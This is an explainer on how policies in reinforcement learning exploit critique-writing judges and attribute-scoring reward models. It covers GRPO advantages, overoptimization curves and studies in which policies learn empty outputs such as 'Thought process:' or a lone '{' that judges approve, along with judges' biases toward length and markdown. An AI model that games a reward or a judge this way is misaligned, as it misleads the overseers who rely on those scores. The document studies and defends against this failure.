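# How policies exploit critique-writing judges and fixed-attribute reward models, and which is easier to catch

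## What are critique-writing judges and fixed-attribute reward models, and what does it mean to exploit them?

Large language models are trained in stages. A model first learns to predict the next word across a great deal of text, then learns to imitate example answers written by people. Reinforcement learning usually comes next. The model, which researchers call the policy at this stage, writes its own answers. A scoring procedure gives each answer a number, called the reward, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers use this stage because people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, and because no single text is the correct one to imitate for qualities such as tone or harmlessness.

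In mathematics and programming, the reward can come from checking the final answer or running a test suite. No such check exists for medical advice or a letter of complaint, so another model has to score the answer. The standard reward model outputs a single number without a reason. Two other designs also give a reason. A critique-writing judge is a language model that writes a critique or a chain of reasoning about the answer and gives a verdict with it. A fixed-attribute reward model scores every answer on the same list of named qualities, such as correctness and coherence, and combines the scores into one. With both designs, a person can read the reason and notice when a score rests on the wrong thing. Training makes this harder because the policy learns to do whatever earns a high score, including things the scoring model rewards by mistake.

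### From a score to a change in the model

How a mistake in the reward gets into the policy depends on the training method. A common one is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which dates from 2024 and which *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calls the workhorse of current reasoning training on checkable answers. The policy writes a group of G answers to the same prompt. The reward scores each of them, and the trainer turns each score r_i into an advantage:

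$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Suppose four answers score 0.3, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.14, so the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Training then raises the probability of the last answer, lowers that of the first, and doesn't push the middle two either way.

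Only score differences within the group affect the advantage. If a scorer gives every answer 0.2 too much, the mean also rises by 0.2 and the error cancels out. An error does harm when it affects only some of the answers. When all the answers score the same, the formula becomes zero divided by zero. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that implementations then set the advantage to zero, so the policy learns nothing from that group.

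GRPO can amplify small differences in score because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If four answers score 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.92, the last gets an advantage of 1.73, the same as a lone correct answer would get in a group scored 0, 0, 0 and 1. If the extra 0.02 comes from a quirk of the scorer, training reinforces that quirk as strongly as it would reinforce the correct answer. This division is the contested step in GRPO, and a variant called Dr. GRPO drops it.

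### A judge that writes before it scores

Given a prompt x and an answer y, a critique-writing judge first generates a critique c, then uses all three to produce a reward score r(x, y, c). *MM-RLHF* (2025), a project on models that handle images as well as text, does this with two parts of one network, a critique head that writes c and a scoring head that takes x, y and c and returns a number. Other judges write their verdicts in words. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, describes verdicts on a single answer ("3 out of 5") and verdicts between two ("Response 1 is better"), and the judges in *EnGRICH* (2026) write a critique and then choose A or B. A verdict in words can still yield a finely graded number. In GenRM, one method in the survey, the model is prompted to say whether the answer is correct, and the probability it gives to the word "Yes" is the reward.

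In r(x, y, c), the score depends directly on the answer y as well as on the critique c. A feature of the answer can therefore raise the score without appearing in the critique, which limits the critique's usefulness as a check. The judge also has no fixed set of criteria. One critique may focus on factual accuracy and the next on tone, and the answer's wording can influence which one the judge focuses on.

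### A model that adds up named scores

A fixed-attribute reward model has its agenda settled in advance. It gives each answer a score r_1 to r_K on K named qualities, and the reward is the weighted sum

$$R = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_K r_K$$

The list of separate scores, before the addition, is the answer's reward profile.

The best-known early example is ArmoRM, which Wang, Xiong and colleagues built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and described in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024). They replaced the layer that predicts the next word with one that has 19 outputs, one per quality. The qualities came from eight existing datasets in which people or models had rated answers. HelpSteer supplied helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. UltraFeedback supplied an overall score, instruction-following,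 truthfulness, honesty and a second version of helpfulness. A safety dataset added one output, a code dataset added five, including readability and style, and the other three were general quality scores. They rescaled all ratings to lie between 0 and 1 and trained the layer to predict them. They kept the two helpfulness scores separate because about 200 people in the United States had produced the HelpSteer ratings, while GPT-4 had produced the UltraFeedback ratings under different instructions.

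The weights depend on the prompt. Safety should count heavily when a prompt invites a dangerous answer and hardly at all when it asks for help with algebra, so a second, smaller network, called the gating network, reads the prompt and sets 19 weights that are never negative and always sum to one. Wang and colleagues trained it on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better, adjusting the weights until the better answer tended to get the higher total. Because the gating network never receives the answer, a policy cannot get more favourable weights by changing what it writes, and can exploit the reward model only through the individual scores. With a critique-writing judge, the answer can also influence how much weight each quality gets.

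Then there is the correction for length. Most of the 19 scores turned out to rise with verbosity, and since the weights cannot be negative, a plain weighted sum would have favoured long answers. Wang and colleagues replaced each score by

$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda_i \, r_{\text{verbosity}}$$

and chose each λ_i so that the corrected score had zero correlation with verbosity across the UltraFeedback answers. Multiplied out, this gives verbosity a negative weight in the total. It is a neat repair, but it holds for UltraFeedback answers. A policy in training soon writes answers unlike any in that dataset, and for those nothing keeps the correlation at zero.

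ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a test of how often a reward model prefers the better of two answers. An ordinary single-number model on the same Llama base scored 83.6, and GPT-4 Turbo, acting as a judge, scored 84.2. So at the time, scoring a fixed list of named attributes did not reduce accuracy. Wang and colleagues argue that the list makes problems easier to diagnose. If 60% of an answer's score came from its length and 40% from its helpfulness, a developer could see the problem and shift the weight to helpfulness. That argument holds for how the scores are added up, which is fully open to inspection, but not for how each score is produced. The "honesty" output is a prediction of the honesty rating that an earlier rater would have given, made from a language model's internal state, and no part of ArmoRM explains how it arrived at that prediction.

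### One answer, scored three ways

A rubric reward falls between the two designs. A person or, often, another model writes a list of criteria for each prompt, and a judge marks each criterion as met or not met. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) studies a version in which every criterion has a weight and the reward is the earned weight divided by the total weight. Negative weights mark things to avoid, and an answer earns those points by avoiding them. A rubric has named, weighted items like a fixed-attribute model, although the items change from prompt to prompt, and it relies on a language model to read and judge the answer, as a critique-writing judge does.

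For example, suppose a user asks why water boils at a lower temperature in the mountains. The policy answers that air pressure is lower there, that water boils at about 80 °C at 3,000 metres, and that pasta therefore takes longer to cook. The explanation is right, but the boiling point at that altitude is about 90 °C.

A critique-writing judge might produce this: "The answer correctly names lower air pressure as the cause and gives an accurate boiling point. The remark about cooking is useful. 8 out of 10." A fixed-attribute model, cut down here to three qualities, might produce this:

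| Quality | Score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.400 |
| Helpfulness | 0.85 | 0.3 | 0.255 |
| Coherence | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.190 |
| Total | | | 0.845 |

Both failed to catch the false figure. The critique contains a false sentence that a reader can check, but it could just as easily have left out the boiling point, and then the reader would have had nothing to check. In the table, the error is hidden in an unremarkable correctness score of 0.80, and no entry identifies the temperature as wrong. But a developer can average that column over 10,000 answers and plot it weekly, which nobody can do with written critiques until someone converts them to numbers.

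A rubric for the same prompt might have three criteria: names lower air pressure (weight 5), gives the boiling point to within two degrees (weight 3), and mentions longer cooking times (weight 2). A judge that wrongly accepts 80 °C as the boiling point gives the answer 10 out of 10 instead of 7.

### What exploitation means

Liu and colleagues define reward hacking as training that drives the policy toward answers with a high learned reward but without the high true quality that the reward is meant to represent. The training reward rises while quality stalls or falls. They stress that a reward model can be accurate on average and still fail in this way. The error that matters is the error on the answers that training selects, and training selects answers for their high scores, so the policy tends to move toward answers that the model overrates. These answers may have been rare or absent in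 the reward model's training data. Good results on held-out comparisons are therefore weak evidence that a reward is safe to optimize.

The general principle is Goodhart's law, which is older than language models: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect for reward models. Human judgments of quality are expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then trained a policy against a proxy and tracked the policy's gold score.

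The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score went on climbing. Gao and colleagues fitted the shape with simple formulas. Let d be the distance that the policy has moved from its starting point (the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ). For best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks one, the gold score follows

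$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

and for reinforcement learning

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where α captures how fast quality improves at first and β how strongly the errors bite. The first curve peaks at d = α/2β and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. The second peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). The best-of-n formula also passed a real test: Gao and colleagues settled on it with data up to n = 1,000 and it then held up to n = 60,000.

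Larger proxies and more labels gave better gold scores. A larger policy did not overoptimize more. Gold scores for policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance from the starting point. The usual safeguard, a penalty for moving away from the starting point, had much the same effect in these runs as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

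The fall in the gold score is more informative than the rise. If a proxy were simply the gold score plus independent, well-behaved noise, picking answers by the proxy would still improve quality, but more slowly than the proxy suggested. For quality to fall, either the noise must have a wilder distribution or the errors must be tied to features that the policy can learn to produce. The gold standard in this experiment was itself a model, so the curves describe how one learned reward diverged from another, and people might have diverged from the proxy sooner or later than the gold model did. Later work keeps the same basic plan with better stand-ins for true quality. *Rubric Dropout*, for instance, which trains on random subsets of a rubric's criteria, measures hacking as the gap between the training reward and a quality signal independent of the training judge and its rubrics. A reference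 judge is a stronger judge or panel that has no part in training and serves as the standard of quality.

### Three answers and a misleading reward

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example, small enough to work by hand, of how a reward can be a good guide to quality but a bad target for optimization. A policy can give one of three answers. Each answer has a true quality q and a score s on some spurious feature, and its reward is 0.6q + 0.4s.

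| Answer | Frequency before training | True quality | Spurious score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The reward is highest for C, the worst of the three answers, but it looks trustworthy before training. Its correlation with quality is 0.88 across the policy's answers, because nearly all of them are A or B, which the reward ranks correctly. Average quality at this point is 0.743.

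Gans models training as a reweighting in which each answer's frequency is multiplied by exp(r/λ). A small λ means hard optimization. At the limit the policy gives only answer C and average quality is 0.4. The stages in between, worked out from the same formula, are worth seeing:

| λ | A | B | C | Average reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
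| 0.035 | 91.7% | 1.7% | 6.6% | 0.619 | 0.862 |
| 0.00625 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0.630 | 0.650 |
| 0.005 | 31% | 0% | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| toward 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

This is a small-scale version of Gao and colleagues' curve. Quality improves at first because the easiest way to gain reward is to stop giving answer B. Once B is gone, the policy can gain more reward only by moving from A to C. Reward rises all the way down the table, but quality falls by more than half over the last 0.02 of that rise.

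GRPO would move in the same direction. In a group with one answer of each kind, the advantages are 0.56 for A, −1.40 for B and 0.84 for C, so GRPO reinforces C, the worst answer, most strongly. C's rarity gives little protection, because with eight answers per group, C appears in about one group in seven from the start of training.

### Misreading the answer, or leaving something off the list

The spurious feature in Gans's example could be anything, but its source matters a good deal for catching exploitation. The scorer may misread the answer and credit something that the answer omits or gets wrong, as the judge did when it accepted 80 °C. The scorer may also read the answer correctly but apply an incomplete list of criteria. If the rubric above had no boiling-point criterion, the flawed answer would earn 7 out of 7 without any mistake by the judge. A badly chosen weight belongs with the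 incomplete list, since giving a quality a weight of zero has the same effect as leaving it out.

Mahmoud and colleagues make this distinction for rubric rewards, calling misreading "verifier failure" and gaps in the list "rubric-design limitations", and they test for each separately. To find misreading, they give a panel of stronger judges the same answers and rubric, then look for criteria that the training judge credited and the panel rejected. To find gaps in the list, they compare strong judges who use the rubric with strong judges who rate the whole answer without one.

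The distinction also applies to the other two designs, though the second kind of error looks different in each. Anyone can read ArmoRM's list of 19 attributes before training starts. None of them is for flattering the user, so a developer can predict that flattery will go unpunished unless one of the other scores happens to penalize it. A critique-writing judge could in principle criticize flattery or anything else, but whether it does is determined separately for each answer. When it omits a problem, the only evidence is a critique that discusses other things.

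## How can a few meaningless tokens win a judge's approval, and when does a policy find them?

A judge may misread one detail of a real answer, such as a boiling point of 80 °C, and accept it. Some judges also approve answers with nothing in them. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found this when a training run went wrong. They were training Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter policy, on 30,000 questions, with a much larger model from the same family, Qwen2.5-72B, as the judge. The judge received each question with a correct reference answer and the policy's answer, and replied YES (reward 1) or NO (reward 0).

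During training, the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Zhao and colleagues then gave the trained policy 5,000 new questions. It answered 94% of them with only "Thought Process:" and another 3% with "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge approved about 90% of these answers, even though it had the correct answer to each question for comparison.

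This judge replied with a single word and wrote no critique. Other judges in the experiments below reason in writing before giving a verdict, and several of them also approved empty answers.

### Ten strings, five benchmarks

To find out how common the weakness was, Zhao and colleagues submitted ten strings as complete answers to questions from five benchmarks. Four were a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The other six were phrases that usually open a solution: "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step.", "Solution", and the words for "solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. None of the strings answers anything, so every approval is a false positive. GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (secondary-school problems) and AIME (competition problems) cover mathematics, while Multi-subject RLVR and NaturalReasoning cover general subjects.

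| Judge | Average false positive rate | Highest rate | String and benchmark with the highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | blank space, AIME |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.9% | 92.0% | blank space, AIME |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | "Thought process:", GSM8K |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | "Let's solve this problem step by step.", GSM8K |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3% | 54.1% | "Thought process:", Multi-subject RLVR |
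| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | "Solution", MATH |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | blank space, MATH |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% | "Thought process:", AIME |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | "Let's solve this problem step by step.", GSM8K |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% | blank space, NaturalReasoning |

Developers trained Omni-Judge, General-Verifier and Multi-sub RM specifically for judging. The others are general-purpose models from 2024 and 2025, which newer models have since replaced.

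A judge's highest approval rate for these strings matters more than its average, because a policy needs only one string that works. General-Verifier's average was 9.7%, but it approved "Thought process:" 87% of the time on AIME. Approval rates also vary by dataset, so a check on one can miss a weakness that appears on another. Claude 4 Sonnet approved a blank space on 57.7% of MATH problems and on none of the Multi-subject questions.

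Blocking the ten strings wouldn't solve the problem. Zhao and colleagues searched about 1.5 million short texts for the ones most similar to their English phrases, and GPT-4o approved one of them, "Let's do this step by step.", on half of the GSM8K problems.

### Larger judges were often worse

A larger judge can be easier to fool than a smaller one. Zhao and colleagues tested seven sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The smallest model had the lowest false positive rate, but it was useless as a judge. Its agreement with GPT-4o's verdicts on real answers was 0.10 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The false positive rate jumped at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, was low at 7 and 14 billion, where agreement was also good, and climbed again at 32 and 72 billion.

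Their tentative explanation is that the largest models solve the question themselves, compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of the policy's answer, and reply YES because the two match. If so, a judge that never sees the question should do better, since it has nothing to solve. Removing the question from the prompt cut the 72-billion-parameter model's average false-positive rate from 87.6% to 0.0% on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on NaturalReasoning.

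The explanation therefore accounts for the mathematics questions but not for many of the general ones. Removing the question also helped the 7-billion-parameter model, which Zhao and colleagues did not suspect of solving problems on its own. Most of the evidence on size comes from one family of models, and the gap between the two Llama 3 judges is under four percentage points.

### Training a judge to reject empty openings

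To fix the problem, Zhao and colleagues trained judges on many examples of what they should reject. They drew 20,000 questions from an existing set of 160,000 judged answers, had GPT-4o-mini write step-by-step solutions, and kept only the first sentence of each. These sentences usually just announced the task, such as "To solve the problem, we need to find the mode, median, and average". They labelled all 20,000 sentences NO, added them to the original 160,000 answers, and fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on the combined set. They call the resulting models Master-RMs.

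The 7-billion-parameter Master-RM approved the ten strings 0.1% of the time on average and 2.9% at worst, although none of them was in its training data. Training a model to output NO more often could also make it reject good answers, but Master-RM's agreement with human verdicts on 500 real answers was 0.90, about the same as GPT-4o's.

The fragments account for less of the improvement than these figures suggest. Multi-sub RM was trained from the same base model on the same 160,000 examples, without the fragments, and its average rate was 1.1%, compared with 12.6% for the untrained Qwen2.5-7B. Ordinary training in judging therefore accounts for most of the drop in the average rate. Adding the fragments lowered the highest rate from 11.5% to 2.9%.

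The repair is incomplete. *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) found several hundred further strings, and at least one of them got past the published 7-billion-parameter Master-RM on 2% to 10% of questions, depending on the benchmark. Repairing a judge in this general way did help during training. With an unrepaired Qwen3-30B judge, five of ten runs on MATH produced at least 200 wrongly approved answers out of 8,000, compared with none of ten with the repaired judge.

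### A weakness that one policy exploits and another never finds

Five of those ten runs went wrong and five did not, though all ten used the same judge with the same weakness. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had reported a more puzzling case in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. They used a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, to judge mathematical answers that a rule-based checker had rejected, then fine-tuned it to judge better. Its precision rose from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall, the share of correct answers it recognised, from 0.49 to 0.62.

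Only the more accurate judge failed during training. After about 450 iterations, the reward rose sharply while quality fell according to GPT-4o, the reference judge. The policy had learned to answer with a lone "{" or long stretches of gibberish. This did not happen with the original judge, even though it also accepted symbols and gibberish in more than a fifth of direct tests. Huang and colleagues guessed that their policy was too weak to exploit it.

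Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, offer a more exact account. Training can reinforce an empty answer only if the policy happens to write it and the judge happens to approve it. They multiply the two rates and call the product exposure. With N answers per training step,

$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times \text{FPR}$$

where p is the share of the starting policy's answers that follow the pattern, and FPR is the judge's false positive rate for that pattern. Exposure is the number of empty answers of one kind that the reward will pay for in each step, at least at the beginning.

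Suppose a policy writes 256 answers per step. It writes "{" in 3% of them, and the judge approves "{" 60% of the time, so about 4.6 of these answers are rewarded per step (256 × 0.03 × 0.6). It writes "Thought process:" in only 1% of its answers, and the judge approves that 90% of the time, so about 2.3 are rewarded. "{" therefore has the higher exposure, although testing only the judge would make "Thought process:" look like the bigger risk.

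Exposure also roughly predicts when a pattern takes hold. In Lyu and colleagues' runs, this happened after the pattern had earned between 234 and 804 rewards, so doubling the exposure roughly halved the wait. Their fitted formula puts the onset near step 58 for an exposure of 4.6 and near step 119 for 2.3.

### Thirty-six runs

Lyu and colleagues tested the idea on 14 kinds of empty answer, 13 from Huang and colleagues and one from Zhao and colleagues. These include symbols, gibberish, bare assurances that the answer is correct, and text made to look like a system message. They used Qwen2.5-1.5B as the policy and trained it with GRPO for 300 steps in each run.

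On its own, the policy almost never wrote such answers. Only 19 of 174,760 sampled responses fitted any of the 14 patterns, so even a judge that approved all of them would have given an exposure below 0.03. The researchers therefore planted the patterns before reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, replacing some with empty ones so that each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the set. They rotated these percentages across three versions of the policy, so that a pattern common in one version was rare in another while the judge's weakness stayed the same.

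The 36 runs covered seven judges. Twenty-four runs tested four judges with each of the three policy versions, on both a hard and an easy set of problems. Nine more tested the other three judges on hard problems, and three used a policy with nothing planted. A pattern counted as exploited when its share of wrong but approved answers rose by at least five percentage points and stayed up at the next evaluation.

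Lyu and colleagues computed each pattern's exposure before training, and in all 12 runs where the policy exploited the judge, it exploited the pattern with the highest exposure first. The judge's false positive rate alone predicted the right pattern in six of those runs, and the policy's rate of writing each pattern predicted it in two. The results for Huang and colleagues' puzzle were also as expected. The fine-tuned judge approved "{" on 63% of problems, while the judge it was tuned from approved it on 13%. On the hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original judge in one, which was the only run where the original's highest exposure passed 1.92. The policy did not exploit any pattern with exposure below 1.92 in any of the 36 runs.

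These 12 successes are not fully independent, because the runs start from only three versions of the policy. The false positive rate also helps predict which patterns are exploited. When one exploited and one unexploited pattern are drawn at random from the runs with the first four judges, exposure ranks the exploited one higher 97% of the time, and the false positive rate alone does so 94% of the time. Exposure is mainly useful for predicting which of several weak spots the policy will exploit first.

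Six further runs put that to a harder test. Lyu and colleagues planted just two patterns at a time, in 3% to 3.8% of the examples, and chose pairs in which one pattern was commoner and the other easier to get approved. Exposure was right in all six. Three of them looked like this:

| Judge | Pattern | Share of answers | False positive rate | Exposure | Exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | "{" | 2.5% | 0.69 | 4.33 | from step 40 |
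| Qwen2.5-7B | "Thought process:" | 0.7% | 0.86 | 1.46 | from step 50 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | claim of expert analysis | 2.1% | 0.61 | 3.33 | from step 60 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | claim that a proof exists | 0.6% | 0.90 | 1.35 | no |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | claim that a proof exists | 1.4% | 0.90 | 3.23 | from step 60 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | fake system message | 1.9% | 0.30 | 1.43 | no |

The same claim that a proof exists failed in one run and succeeded in another with the same judge, because the policy wrote it more than twice as often in the second run.

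### Runs in which nobody planted anything

Planting is the main limit on this evidence. In Lyu and colleagues' three unplanted runs the policy exploited nothing, so those runs cannot show that exposure predicts what a policy finds unaided. Policies did find such patterns unaided in Zhao and colleagues' collapsed run, in Huang and colleagues' run and in half of Li and colleagues' runs. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for agents, reports that an agent in training learned to put strings of increasingly complex code into its actions until the judge wrongly approved them. Its developers stopped this by adding a check on style. None of these four studies measured how often the starting policy wrote the winning pattern, so we don't know whether exposure would have predicted it.

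Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately gave a judge known weaknesses by adding 0.5 to its normal score whenever an answer had a chosen feature (certain words, a blessing, praise for itself or a particular layout). The bonus was the same size in all eight runs, but the policy found one feature at step 68, another at step 478 and two not at all. The judge's weakness alone therefore doesn't explain when a policy finds it. Wang and colleagues suspect that the two missing features were too rare in the policy's answers.

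They also noticed that the policy was quicker to exploit a feature that already tended to appear in its good answers, which exposure does not capture. On one dataset, the favoured words were slightly more common in good answers than in bad ones, and exploitation began at step 116. Self-praise was considerably rarer in good answers, and its exploitation did not begin until step 478. A feature can spread because it correlates with real quality, before the bonus has had much effect. A lone "{" cannot spread this way, so leaving this out matters little for empty answers but more for subtler flaws. This pattern comes from only six exploited runs, so it needs further testing.

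A low starting rate doesn't guarantee safety either. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic with a checker that also accepted any answer containing a certain keyword. At the start, the checker's false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that happen to contain the keyword, so it is closely related to exposure. They found that training could collapse completely even when this rate started very low. The threshold of 1.92 is specific to Lyu and colleagues' set-up and its 300 steps.

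### Hard prompts make an empty answer pay

In Lyu and colleagues' experiment, every run in which the policy exploited the judge used hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easy problems, solved five to seven times in eight, even patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 did not lead to exploitation. The judges were no stricter on the easy problems, approving 14.7% of the empty answers on both sets in the first ten steps.

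The difference lies in how GRPO turns rewards into advantages, by comparing each answer with the rest of its group. For a group of eight in which the judge approves a share q, an approved answer gets the advantage

$$A = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

(The 7 appears because Lyu and colleagues use the sample standard deviation. Dividing by the full group size would make the values about 7% larger.) Suppose the problem is hard, the seven real attempts all fail, and the judge approves a lone "{". Then q is 1/8, and the "{" gets an advantage of 2.47. On an easy problem, where the judge also approves five correct answers, q is 6/8 and the advantage is 0.54. The same mistake by the judge pushes the policy more than four times as strongly on the hard problem.

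Because the judge sometimes rejects an empty answer such as "{", and those rejections count against it, the answer gains on average only if the judge approves it more often than the policy's typical answer. On the hard problems, the vulnerable judges approved about 20% of all answers, so a pattern with a false positive rate of 0.6 would do much better than average and training would reinforce it. On the easy problems, which the policy can often solve honestly, they approved about 65%, so the same pattern would do slightly worse than average and training would discourage it.

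Dr. GRPO, the variant that omits the division by the standard deviation, would narrow the gap, but Lyu and colleagues calculate that an approved answer would still be reinforced about twice as strongly on the hard problems as on the easy ones. The two sets of problems also came from different mixtures of sources and may differ in more than difficulty, which leaves some doubt about the comparison.

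### After the first exploit

Exposure describes only the starting policy, which soon changes. In both runs where "{" competed with "Thought process:", the policy adopted "{" first and had switched to "Thought process:" by step 300. Once "{" makes up most of a group, the group's average approval rate is close to the judge's rate for "{", about 69%, so "Thought process:", at 86%, is above average. The policy therefore tends to adopt the more common pattern first and switch to the more reliable one later, provided it still writes the reliable one occasionally. In one run it had stopped writing the more reliable pattern, and it continued to use the first.

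Patching a judge one string at a time is unlikely to stop a policy from exploiting it. In two runs, Lyu and colleagues repeated the training with a rule that blocked the winning pattern. The policy found another within the same 300 steps, only 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 in the other.

An exploit does more damage when it interferes with solving the problem. When Egashira and colleagues' checker accepted any answer containing "Certainly", the models put the word at the front and still did mostly correct arithmetic, though their progress stalled below its normal level. When the keyword was "python", they wrote imitation code, made up its output and fell to almost no correct answers. An answer consisting only of "{" is the extreme case, since it contains no solution.

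### What newer judges accept

Lyu and colleagues audited some judges more recent than Zhao and colleagues'. They tested one string for each of the 14 patterns on 471 mathematics problems. Qwen3.8-27B, released in 2026, accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% of the problems, "True" on 0.4%, and none of the other strings. They didn't train a policy against it because no pattern could have reached a meaningful exposure. xVerify-0.5B, a small model built only for checking answers, accepted no string on more than 0.4% of the problems, and no policy exploited it. Huang and colleagues had already trained against a larger xVerify without trouble.

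Newer judges can still be fooled, though. Qwen3.6-35B, also from 2026, rejected nearly everything else but accepted a lone "{" on 84.7% of the problems. In the run where "{" made up only 0.3% of the fine-tuning examples, the policy never exploited it, as Lyu and colleagues had predicted. A developer would have to test each judge separately, with the prompt and settings that training will use, and the result would cover only the strings tested.

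### Would the same account fit an attribute scorer?

A fixed-attribute reward model doesn't approve answers, so it has no false positive rate in this sense, but it can still overrate an empty answer. Li and colleagues tried their strings on a 70-billion-parameter model that scores answers from 1 to 5. The model gave 81% of the strings a score of 4 or more, compared with 38% of ordinary bad answers.

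In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) show a policy exploiting a reward that a program computes without a judge. Their 4-billion-parameter policy had to explain why an access rule had allowed or blocked a request by naming the features of the request that mattered. The training reward checked whether the named features were enough to settle the decision, but not whether all of them were needed, so naming nearly everything scored well. The policy came to name about eight features on average, and in one case it named eight when three had decided the matter. Its training reward reached 0.94 while its true score, which another program could compute exactly, fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that a policy exploits a score's generosity towards behaviour that the policy "can reach". This is close to exposure, with generosity in place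 of the false positive rate and reach in place of the policy's own rate.

Neither experiment used a reward model with a fixed list of learned attributes, so extending their results to one is an inference. The natural way to do this is to keep p and replace the false positive rate with a margin, which is the pattern's average total score minus the average for the policy's other answers to the same prompt. A pattern with a large p and a positive margin should spread first.

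GRPO amplifies small differences between graded scores, so the risky prompts for an attribute scorer would be those on which the policy's honest answers all score about the same, whether or not those prompts are hard.

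## How do length, self-preference and persuasive wording raise a judge's score?

A lone "{" is easier to spot as an exploit than a real answer that is padded, written in a style familiar to the judge, or supplemented with words that argue for a high mark. Researchers have mostly studied judges' biases toward such answers with fixed tests, in which a judge scores prepared answers and no policy is trained. These tests can reveal a bias, but it takes a training run to find out whether a policy will exploit it.

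### Longer answers of equal quality

*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces length bias in policies to human preference datasets, many of which favour the longer of two answers. A reward model trained on this data learns to associate length with quality, and the policy then writes longer answers without improving their content.

Longer answers often contain more of what the user needs, so a fair test of length bias has to hold quality constant. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, built 50 pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. An unbiased judge should call every pair a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs where the judge chose the longer answer minus the share where it chose the shorter one. Soumik also built pairs with the same content in markdown (formatting such as headings and bullet points) and in plain prose,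 and calculated the score the same way.

| Judge | Bias towards the longer answer | Bias towards markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

On 50 pairs, Llama's +0.44 is a margin of 22 verdicts. Claude's −0.12 is a margin of only six, which is weak evidence that it prefers short answers. Soumik also truncated some answers so that the longer one in each pair was more complete, and all five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. GPT-4o and Claude could evidently tell padding from substance, while the other three judges rewarded both.

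Formatting had a larger effect than length on four of the five judges. On 30 of the pairs, every judge except GPT-4o chose markdown between 73% and 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average.

People favour longer answers, and some judges favour them even more. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, found that GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers 11.3 percentage points more than human raters did, and Llama 3.3 70B 9.9 points more. Two small judges, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini, favoured them about two points less than the raters did. When the human raters called a tie and the judge didn't, the judge picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time, from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue, the length bias was 17.3% for judges and 12.9% for people.

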